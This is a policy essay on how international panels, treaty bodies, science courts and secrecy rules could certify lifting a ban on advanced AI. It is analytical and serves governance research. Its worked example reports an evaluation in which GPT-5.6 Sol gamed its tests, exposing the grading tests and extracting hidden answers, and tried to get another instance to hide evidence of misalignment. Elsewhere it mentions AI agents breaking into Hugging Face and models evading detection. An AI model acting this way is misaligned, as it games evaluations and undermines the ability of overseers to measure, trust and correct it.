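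## International scientific panels and treaty bodies

A vote in Congress or a national referendum leaves out people in other countries who would also bear the risk. An international body could give more of them a say. Some international bodies only assess evidence and leave governments to act on it, while others can keep or lift a restriction themselves.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the panel's membership at 40 people, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The panel publishes an annual report on existing research, and shorter briefs when it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and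 the panel may not consider military AI.

According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. AP (2026) quotes the American delegate Lauren Lovelace as saying that her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

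In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In September, the panel published a brief on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel added that stopping the attack did not show that people can reliably control such agents. A statute could use the panel's definition in its criteria for ending the ban.

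The panel could not certify that a ban may end under its present mandate. It reviews existing research and has no power to test models or demand developers' data. It might still report that a criterion had been met, since that would be a factual finding, but governments would first have to agree on the criterion. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in 2027, and support for UN work on AI is uneven. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

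The panel's reliance on consensus would cause a further problem. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. In the UN transcript of the launch, Ressa calls the result "the minimum we all agree on" and the floor of the members' concern. A panel that works this way will understate dangers that most but not all of its members believe in. But if governments asked it whether a system was safe, the same practice would let a few doubters block a finding that it was. The wording of the question would therefore determine whether consensus was needed to call a system dangerous or to call it safe.

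The report also doesn't define consensus. It describes "broad consensus" among the members, none of whom is expected to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report gives no threshold for consensus and doesn't explain how the panel handles minority views. The founding resolution had left the panel to write its own rules of procedure, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

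### Whether governments should approve the text

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England. About a hundred experts contribute to it, and they published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. Some 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the independent experts decide what the report contains. They review evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on the available safeguards, but do not recommend policies.

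The UN likewise has no power to review or approve its panel's findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, scientists write the long reports, but government delegates must all approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters.

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but it also lets governments remove true statements that embarrass them. In 2014, governments cut figures that grouped emissions by countries' income from the summary on limiting climate change, although the figures stayed in the full report. The process is also slow. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years, while the UN's AI panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months after the attack.

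If the exit criteria for an AI ban required a finding that governments had approved line by line, the United States or China could block the finding itself. A government that wanted to keep the ban could then claim that the science was still unsettled instead of stating its position. It would be better for governments to agree on the questions in advance and let experts answer them. Governments would still vote on authorisation.

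### Making "broad scientific consensus" testable

The Statement on Superintelligence makes "broad scientific consensus" a condition for lifting its proposed prohibition. A certifier would need to measure that consensus, and there are at least three ways to do so.

The simplest procedure is a panel vote, with a threshold fixed in advance and published dissents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests that an advisory council should aim for consensus on the final report but be able to approve it by a two-thirds majority. It also provides for notes of dissenting opinions. These let readers see whether the minority objects to a detail or to the whole conclusion.

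If a panel decides by vote, whoever appoints its members can largely determine the result. With 40 members and a two-thirds rule, 27 votes would be enough, so replacing a few members could reverse a close finding. The UN panel is balanced across regions and disciplines, which makes it more representative but also means that many members are not experts on controlling AI. These members might vote based more on whom they trust than on their own reading of the evidence.

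A survey avoids the problem of appointments by asking a whole profession. The certifier would have to define the population, for example everyone who had published at certain conferences in the past five years, and the share that must agree. The result can depend on whether that share is calculated from all responses or only from those that take a position. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues examined the abstracts of almost 12,000 papers on climate change and found that 97% of those that took a position on its cause agreed that humans were warming the planet. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, probably in most cases because the researchers saw no need to state the obvious. On a disputed question about AI, silence could equally mean doubt.

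The wording of a survey question can also change the result. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. If a statute required 80% agreement among respondents and the response rate were the same, 12% of the profession could satisfy it. Many respondents would also work for developers, and few would have read the safety case.

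Structured elicitation uses fewer people and requires more work from each. Each expert studies the evidence and gives a probability, such as the chance that within ten years operators will lose the ability to shut a system down. A facilitator circulates the answers and the reasons for them anonymously, and the experts may revise their answers. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, experts also answer questions to which the organisers know the answers, and the estimates of those who do well receive more weight. A certifier could compare the final probability with a limit the legislature had set beforehand.

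Experts who predict next year's test results well may be no better than others at judging a kind of failure that has never happened. Discussion may also fail to resolve disagreements among experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while people with strong records in general forecasting put it at 0.38%. The two groups remained far apart after months of debate.

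The method of combining experts' estimates can also determine the outcome. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of losing control at one in a million, and a tenth puts it at one in a hundred. The median is one in a million, while the mean is about one in a thousand. If a statute set a limit of one in 100,000 but didn't specify how to combine the estimates, the certifier could choose the result.

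Elicitation seems the best of the three methods for judging a particular system, because the participants can examine it first. The certifier should publish each expert's number and reasoning, so that legislators can see whether one expert found a serious flaw that a reassuring average hides. None of the three methods can make up for limited evidence. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguishes what scientists know about AI risk from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and says experts still disagree about the latter. A decision to lift the ban would depend mostly on extrapolation.

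### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission has a scientific committee, but its member governments decide the catch limits. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. They promised to keep the decision under review on "the best scientific advice", to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest, and to "consider modification" of the zero limits. Any new catch limit needs three-quarters of the votes cast, so the moratorium continues if the members cannot agree.

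By 1990 the scientific committee had assessed several whale stocks, and the commission left the catch limits at zero. The committee then finished the Revised Management Procedure, an algorithm that calculates a safe catch limit from records of past catches and survey estimates of current whale numbers. The limit is zero for any stock below 54% of its estimated size before whaling. The scientists wanted the procedure to protect whales even if their own assumptions were wrong, so they tested it on simulated populations over 100 years, including cases in which the catch records missed half the whales killed. An AI certifier could similarly test its decision rule by simulating what would happen if its safety tests missed half of the dangerous systems.

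The committee unanimously recommended the procedure, but the commission declined to adopt it in 1993. Philip Hammond, the committee's chair, resigned, asking what the point of a scientific committee was if the commission treated its unanimous advice with contempt. A year later the commission accepted the procedure, but it would not set catch limits until members had also agreed on rules for inspection and observers. Negotiations on those rules stalled in 2006. The moratorium is still in force, and Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted whales despite it.

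Whaling countries say the commission overruled science. The convention requires catch limits to rest on scientific findings, and its stated purpose includes the "orderly development of the whaling industry". The scientists did the work the commission had asked for, and the commission then added another condition. Some governments, including Australia's, opposed commercial whaling in principle, so no inspection scheme would have won their votes.

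Defenders of the commission answer that its members had promised only to consider a change. Scientists can calculate how many whales a fleet may kill without depleting a stock, but governments have to decide whether killing them is acceptable. The demand for inspection was also reasonable, because around the time of the dispute Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had concealed catches of more than 100,000 whales over several decades. A catch limit does little good if crews ignore it, and false records would have distorted later calculations.

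The International Whaling Commission was right to ask for compliance rules, but governments that opposed all whaling could cite the unfinished rules instead of defending that position. The members never agreed on whether ethical objections could justify keeping the moratorium after the scientists had finished their work. An AI treaty could settle this at the start by requiring separate votes on the safety finding, the compliance rules and the permission to proceed, each with a deadline. A government could still vote against permission on moral grounds, but it would have to state them openly.

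In 2006 the whaling commission's members declared by 33 votes to 32 that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration left the catch limits unchanged, because changing them required a three-quarters majority.

### Antarctic mining: the regulator comes first

The Madrid Protocol, which states signed in 1991, bans all mining in Antarctica except for scientific research. From 2048, 50 years after the protocol took effect, Article 25 will allow states to change the ban without unanimity. The ban does not expire that year, although many people believe it does.

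Until 2048, every state with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty must agree to an amendment. From then on, any one of these states can call a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, provided this includes three-quarters of the 26 states that had voting rights in 1991. The amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the current voting states have ratified it, including all 26. Each of the 26 can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it.

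Parties can get around this veto. If an amendment has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may withdraw from the protocol on two years' notice. A state that refuses to ratify could then find its rivals bound by neither the old ban nor the new rules. The threat of withdrawal puts pressure on holdouts, but it helps only a group that has already won the vote at the conference.

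Article 25 also requires a binding legal regime for mining before the ban can end, including an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Negotiators produced such a regime in a 1988 convention. It would have let states open an area to mining only by consensus, but it never took effect because Australia and France refused to join.

Article 25 is close to what an AI treaty would need. Ending the mining ban under it would not make mining legal everywhere at once, and a similar rule for AI would stop states from ending a general ban before they had created a body to license individual systems. However, like the conditions for ending the pause in the American bill, Article 25 concerns the regulator and not the safety of the activity, so an AI treaty should also state what a licence applicant must prove.

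### Iraq: sanctions that one veto could keep

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme, and UN inspectors handled the rest. The ban on buying Iraq's oil was to end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps. The Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq separately, in light of the government's "policies and practices".

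The inspectors could report on the facts, but only the UN Security Council could lift the sanctions. Doing so required nine of fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Since the sanctions had no end date, a single veto was enough to keep them in place. A single veto in the Executive Council would likewise be enough to keep the ban in the MIRI draft treaty.

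American leaders said openly that disarmament might not be enough to end the sanctions on Iraq. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. This weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate, because it could disarm and still remain under sanctions.

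Iraq also gave the Council good reasons to distrust it. It hid its biological weapons programme for years, and it secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it could not prove later that they were gone. The inspectors left in 1998, and the Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile in 1991, more than a decade before most of the sanctions ended. In the meantime, the sanctions did great harm to ordinary Iraqis.

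The Council's experience suggests two rules for an AI ban. States should not add conditions once a developer or country has started to comply. Anyone who destroys a forbidden model should do it in front of inspectors, because nobody can later tell a deleted model from a hidden one.

### The IAEA's broader conclusion

Iraq pursued its nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. At the time, the agency mainly checked that states had not diverted declared material. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where it has declared no nuclear material.

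If a state has both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency's staff must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. They compare the state's declarations with satellite images, trade data, environmental samples and inspection results. They repeat the assessment every year, so a state can lose the conclusion. About 75 states have received it in recent years.

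The broader conclusion certifies, as far as anyone can, that a state is hiding nothing. But it rests on an absence of evidence, so its value depends on how likely inspectors would be to notice a secret programme. Laboratories can detect traces of uranium and plutonium in a swab of dust. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace, although its chips and electricity use may reveal it. As training methods improve and runs need fewer chips, a finding of "no indication" would become less reassuring.

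An AI treaty would need a similar certificate, because states that suspect a rival of cheating will want to lift the ban early. The certificate would show only that states were complying with the ban, so the treaty would also need a separate finding on whether general autonomous AI had become safe to build.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the broader conclusion as a criterion for ending restrictions. For example, some UN restrictions on missile-related trade were to end after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for Iran. The agency never did, and they ended on schedule in October 2023. Because the restrictions would lapse anyway, Iran had only limited reason to satisfy the inspectors.

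### Snapback in the Iran deal

The deal's negotiators also reversed the role of the veto, which had protected the sanctions on Iraq. Security Council Resolution 2231 ended earlier UN sanctions on Iran but allowed any state in the deal to notify the Council of "significant non-performance". Unless the Council then adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief, the old sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism diplomats call snapback. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and neither Russia nor China could use a veto to protect Iran.

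Under both arrangements, one permanent member could secure restrictions on its own, but under snapback the relief came first. Governments that distrusted Iran could agree to this because they knew its allies could not block the return of sanctions, and Iran received a benefit it could lose by cheating.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Most of the Council held that the United States was no longer a participant and could not start the process. France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Iran had by then enriched uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months also received only four votes. The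 sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

Iran, Russia and China dispute this. They argue that the three European states had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped steps in its dispute procedure, so their notice had no legal effect. The Europeans reply that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's violations were plain. Resolution 2231 named no court to decide between them. The three objecting governments also maintain that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, its scheduled end date. The Europeans had to act before then or lose the power altogether.

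A snapback clause in an AI treaty should state who may use it, whether a state that has broken its own obligations still can, and who must decide within days if that right is disputed. The power should last as long as the permission it can revoke. A party might still use the clause to halt a competitor, so the treaty would need some penalty for invoking it in bad faith. Snapback would also work less well for AI than it does for sanctions. Sanctions mostly concern future trade, which governments can stop, while a renewed AI ban would also have to cover systems that developers had already built.

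## Hearing contested safety claims: science courts and boards of inquiry

The UN's AI panel published the points on which its members broadly agreed, so readers learned little about where they disagreed. A certifier will often need to know where experts disagree. If a developer claims its system meets the exit criteria and outside scientists deny it, somebody has to test both claims. One way is to have the two sides argue in public before scientists who have no stake in the answer.

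### Kantrowitz's science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the science court in *Science* in 1967. He meant it for decisions that mix science with politics or morals and that governments have to make before scientists agree. He distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political and moral ones, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the proposal.

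A task force that Kantrowitz chaired for President Ford's administration worked out the procedure in 1976. Advocates for each side would be selected in roughly the way agencies select contractors. The advocates would submit statements of fact, which their opponents could accept or challenge. Unchallenged statements would go straight into the published results, and the judges would hear arguments only about the rest.

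The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, quotes the task force's rule against choosing anyone who worked in the disputed area. The judges could conclude that the evidence did not settle a point and suggest research that might, but they would not recommend a policy. Mazur (1993), a sociologist who served on the task force, explains this limit in *The Science Court* with an example from his own earlier proposal. The judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not how many cancers society should accept in return for electricity.

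### Minnesota and the university trials

By January 1977, leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed an experiment, but President Carter took office that month and his administration had other priorities.

The most prominent attempt to hold a science court was in Minnesota, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their fields. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one in early 1977. State regulators had already held hearings, rejected claims that the line would harm people's health, and allowed construction. The courts upheld their decision. A mediator tried to get the utilities and their opponents to agree on terms for a science court, but the court never met, according to Banks's *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (1980). Protesters blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and opponents of the line fired shots that injured a guard, according to MinnPost's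 *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020).

Kantrowitz's supporters blamed the failure on how far the dispute had already gone. The utilities already had permission to build, so they had little to gain from a science court. Mazur saw the same pattern in smaller trials: the side that was losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, and the other side had to be urged. An AI certifier could avoid this problem while a ban is in force, because a developer that wants an exemption has to apply for it, and the statute could make a hearing part of the application.

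Mazur himself ran the first stages of one trial, on the possible hazards of power lines in New York State. The opposing scientists had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. He asked two critics of the lines for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The critics revised the list, and their opponents generally found it much better. Kantrowitz held similar hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on leaked chemicals at Love Canal in New York and on missile defence.

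In these trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. Their remaining disagreements were usually due to a lack of suitable data. Mazur concluded that judges were unnecessary, since they could only report that nobody knew the answer. He would keep a referee to help the two sides list what they agreed and disagreed on.

Field replies that people who benefit from the status quo rarely bargain unless they might lose, so it may help to have someone who can declare the evidence inadequate. Under an AI ban that put the burden of proof on the developer, that declaration would be reason enough to refuse an exemption.

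### The aspartame board

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a full hearing on a disputed safety claim, as a scientific inquiry rather than a trial. In 1974 it approved aspartame, an artificial sweetener made by G.D. Searle. Objectors feared that some of its amino acids were toxic, and in 1975 they agreed to put their case to a public board of inquiry. The FDA then found some of Searle's studies questionable, suspended the approval and postponed the inquiry while auditors checked the data. FDA records show that the board did not convene until January 1980.

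The board's three independent scientists concluded that aspartame did not cause brain damage. They did not find that it caused brain tumours, but they thought Searle had not provided enough evidence to rule them out in rats, so they recommended against approval until there was more research.

The FDA's new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, had a six-member team to help him decide. According to UPI (1987), its three statisticians did not think Searle had proved aspartame safe with "reasonable certainty". Hayes approved it in July 1981, less than three months after taking office. FDA's *Aspartame* (1981) gives his reasons and addresses the board's objections one by one, including how often untreated rats of the same strain develop brain tumours. He also cited additional data from a Japanese study, as a later FDA statement notes.

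The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed the case in 1987. Its report *FDA's Approval of Aspartame* concludes that Hayes had addressed the scientific issues in the board's decision, and *Food and Drug Administration*, GAO's summary of the review, reports no evidence that anyone had pressured him. The FDA still considers aspartame safe, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as possibly carcinogenic in 2023, based on limited evidence.

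Hayes may well have been right about the sweetener, but the procedure let one official replace the finding of the scientists who had heard the case. He also had no other way to approve aspartame, because the law required a food additive to be safe and did not let him accept the board's doubts and decide that the benefits justified the risk. An AI statute that makes a positive finding necessary for authorisation would create the same pressure to change an unfavourable finding. The statute could require the authorising body to send any new evidence back to the panel. Under such a rule, Hayes would have had to ask the board whether the Japanese study changed its conclusion.

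The board also departed from Kantrowitz's plan by recommending a decision. Its factual conclusion was narrower than "ban aspartame" and would have been harder to misread without the recommendation.

### Objections to the science court

Critics argued that nobody can separate facts from values cleanly. The physicist Barry Casper said that choosing which questions the court hears is itself political. Mazur answers that the separation never caused a serious problem in the trials. For example, people could ask whether the Love Canal chemicals had made the neighbours ill without discussing what to do for them. Mazur is convincing about individual questions, but Casper's point about choosing them still holds. A hearing on whether operators can shut a system down may go well and still miss the danger that the system's owner will misuse it. The legislature should therefore list the questions in advance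 and let either side propose more.

Another complaint was that adversaries exaggerate to win. In Mazur's trials, exchanging written claims instead led the scientists to make some statements less extreme or more specific, and some disagreements disappeared as a result. But those trials were low-stakes seminars, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake might be less willing to concede a point.

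Cross-examination can also take years. Field cites a hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts, which lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript. A certifier would need time limits and could handle most questions in writing.

Some critics feared that the court would have too much authority. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin warned that readers might take its findings as definitive and ignore the qualifications, and others thought that scientists with minority views could lose their funding. The task force had said it had no "illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". Persuasion's recent *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* draws on Kantrowitz to defend open debate, arguing that it helps citizens question scientific claims without accepting or rejecting them wholesale. Publishing the arguments and the dissents would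 make the qualifications harder to ignore.

Finally, the two sides may have very unequal resources. The task force wanted the National Science Foundation to pay for the first test case. In an AI case, challengers would also need the same access to the model and its records as the developer's witnesses, and hearings would need to be closed for material too dangerous to publish.

### Adversarial collaboration and challenged safety cases

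In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and write down beforehand what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to angry exchanges in journals. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness tried it and published their results in 2025. The experiments contradicted some predictions of both theories, but neither camp abandoned its theory.

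The Forecasting Research Institute used the method on AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion barely changed either figure. Both groups did agree that it would be informative to test whether an evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. A certifier could use the method to get both sides to accept a test in advance, but shouldn't expect them to agree afterwards that the system is safe.

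A safety case can include objections to its own claims. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, engineers record each reason that a claim might be false, called a defeater, alongside their answer to it. Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied the method to AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), using as their example an argument that a model could not give much help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, but the attempt could improve the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

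Someone other than the developer should look for the defeaters. Anthropic took a step toward this in October 2025, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models together with a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the report's argument. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, and could have chosen a more sympathetic one.

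Appointing a reviewer also does not guarantee a real challenge. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the manufacturer had left many hazards unresolved in the safety case, and that the independent adviser had signed it off without checking it properly. The certifier should therefore appoint the challenger, publish the objections and answer each one before making a finding.

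A written challenge suits technical detail better than a hearing, and its record remains useful when the developer submits a new version. A hearing lets the public see how experts respond when an opponent questions them. A certifier could start with the written challenge and hold a hearing only on objections that remain unresolved.

### A worked example: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

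The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

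Suppose a statute bans systems with a 50% time horizon above 50 hours, and OpenAI asks the certifier to find that one of its models is below the limit.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Result under the 50-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unclear |
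| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

OpenAI's advocate would defend the first figure, 11.3 hours, because it follows METR's standard method and because a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that figure is roughly on a par with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

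The opposing advocate would answer that finding and exploiting a hidden weakness is itself a dangerous capability. The first figure may also understate what the model can do without shortcuts, because it might have solved some of the tasks properly if no shortcuts had been available. The advocate would then ask for the evidence behind METR's broader judgement, which relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

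Neither advocate would have much success defending the 71-hour figure. The interval is so wide because METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the attempts that involved cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and it regards its tasks as unreliable for measuring horizons as long as 270 hours.

The judges could read the transcripts, decide which attempts broke the rules, and check whether the instructions had made those rules clear. They could also ask METR to fix the bugs, reword the instructions and run the tasks again, since METR thinks prompts and wording can affect how often a model cheats. Until METR has rerun the tasks, the judges should find that the evidence does not show which side of the limit the model is on, so OpenAI would lose if it carried the burden of proof.

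They would have more trouble deciding what the cheating implies about safety. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggests that the company would also notice something worse. But in some of the reported incidents, the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may just have learned to evade detection. It says an ordinary test before release cannot rule this out, because checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

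The evaluation also shows why a challenger needs independent access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

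Even with perfect data, the judges could not decide whether cheating should count towards the limit. If legislators worry that AI will automate research, they should probably count only honest solutions, because a faked result does not advance the work. If they worry that a system will escape its operators' control, they also need to measure its skill at getting around restrictions. A statute could set a separate limit for each danger, with its own scoring rule, before any developer applies.

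## Evidence that is secret or dangerous to publish

A public hearing works only if both sides can discuss the evidence openly. Much of the evidence about general autonomous AI would be secret, because developers guard their training methods and governments guard what their intelligence agencies know. Some test results would also be dangerous to publish, because they would help a reader misuse or copy the system. A certifier needs different rules for each of these three kinds of evidence.

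### Trade secrets, state secrets and dangerous information

A trade secret is information, such as a training method, that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Publishing it costs the owner money but doesn't necessarily endanger anyone, and the loss shrinks as the method becomes outdated. A statute could require developers to show the certifier everything as a condition of applying, and let the certifier publish a detail when the public's need for it outweighs the owner's loss. The statute should state these terms in advance. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to protect, but not for disclosing those a company had submitted knowing the government could disclose them.

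Governments keep some evidence secret to protect their intelligence sources and military plans. A certifier might need that evidence to learn whether a rival country is running a covert AI project. It usually can't force a government to hand the evidence over, so the government can release only the parts that support its position. The certifier should give such evidence little weight unless reviewers the government did not choose can examine the underlying material.

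Dangerous information, such as a model's weights or a method for disabling its safeguards, would help someone cause harm or copy the system. Publishing it is unsafe even if the owner consents, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Scher and colleagues describe a strict American law for this problem, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain nuclear topics secret by default, even if a private researcher produced it. Whether this "born secret" rule violates free speech is unresolved. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

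One document can contain both commercial secrets and information that is dangerous to publish. A developer also has an incentive to describe a commercial secret as dangerous, because dangerous information would get stronger and longer protection. The certifier should therefore decide for itself which reason for secrecy applies to each passage.

Secrecy makes the certifier's mistakes harder to catch. The public can't judge the certifier's reasons without seeing the evidence. Other scientists can't repeat a test without the model and the test tasks, although publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. Someone who wants to appeal may not know what to dispute, and a court may have to work from a partly closed record.

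### Redaction and the bird flu papers

The simplest compromise is to publish a redacted report and give the full version to cleared reviewers. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended this for two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each found mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. The board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that could enable misuse. Selected scientists would have received those details, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

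No system existed for giving the redacted details to people who needed them. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) says there was still a "critical need" for one and that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a system, redaction would also have kept the details from health officials who might have used them to watch for dangerous strains.

In February 2012 the scientists presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and then revised their papers. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March to review the new versions. Its members questioned the scientists and considered information from a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes.

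The two sides disagreed about what the mutations did. The majority thought they did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's modified viruses appeared to spread this way and to be as dangerous as the original strain, which is often deadly in people. The majority also expected the data to help health officials monitor the virus. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and that existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible strain in time anyway. Scientists who hadn't seen the papers couldn't help settle either disagreement.

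One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH, whose staff had organised the meeting. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, from the news service of CIDRAP, the research centre he directs, quotes his charge that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he was not alleging a sinister motive. He also objected that many of the experts worked on flu viruses themselves and had an interest in the decision, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that NIH denied the charge and said Osterholm had misunderstood the task, which was to assess the revised papers, not to reconsider the advice on the originals.

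NIH had funded the research under review, as it had with recombinant DNA. Because the meeting was closed, outsiders could hardly judge whether the presentations were balanced. A certifier that holds a closed meeting should at least publish the names and interests of the speakers.

NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. The papers appeared in May and June. The board handled its disagreement well because it published the vote and the reasons on both sides while the papers were still confidential.

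### Closed hearings and special advocates

Britain uses closed hearings when the government wants to deport someone on national security grounds and relies on secret evidence. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the evidence and represents the interests of the person excluded from the hearing. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

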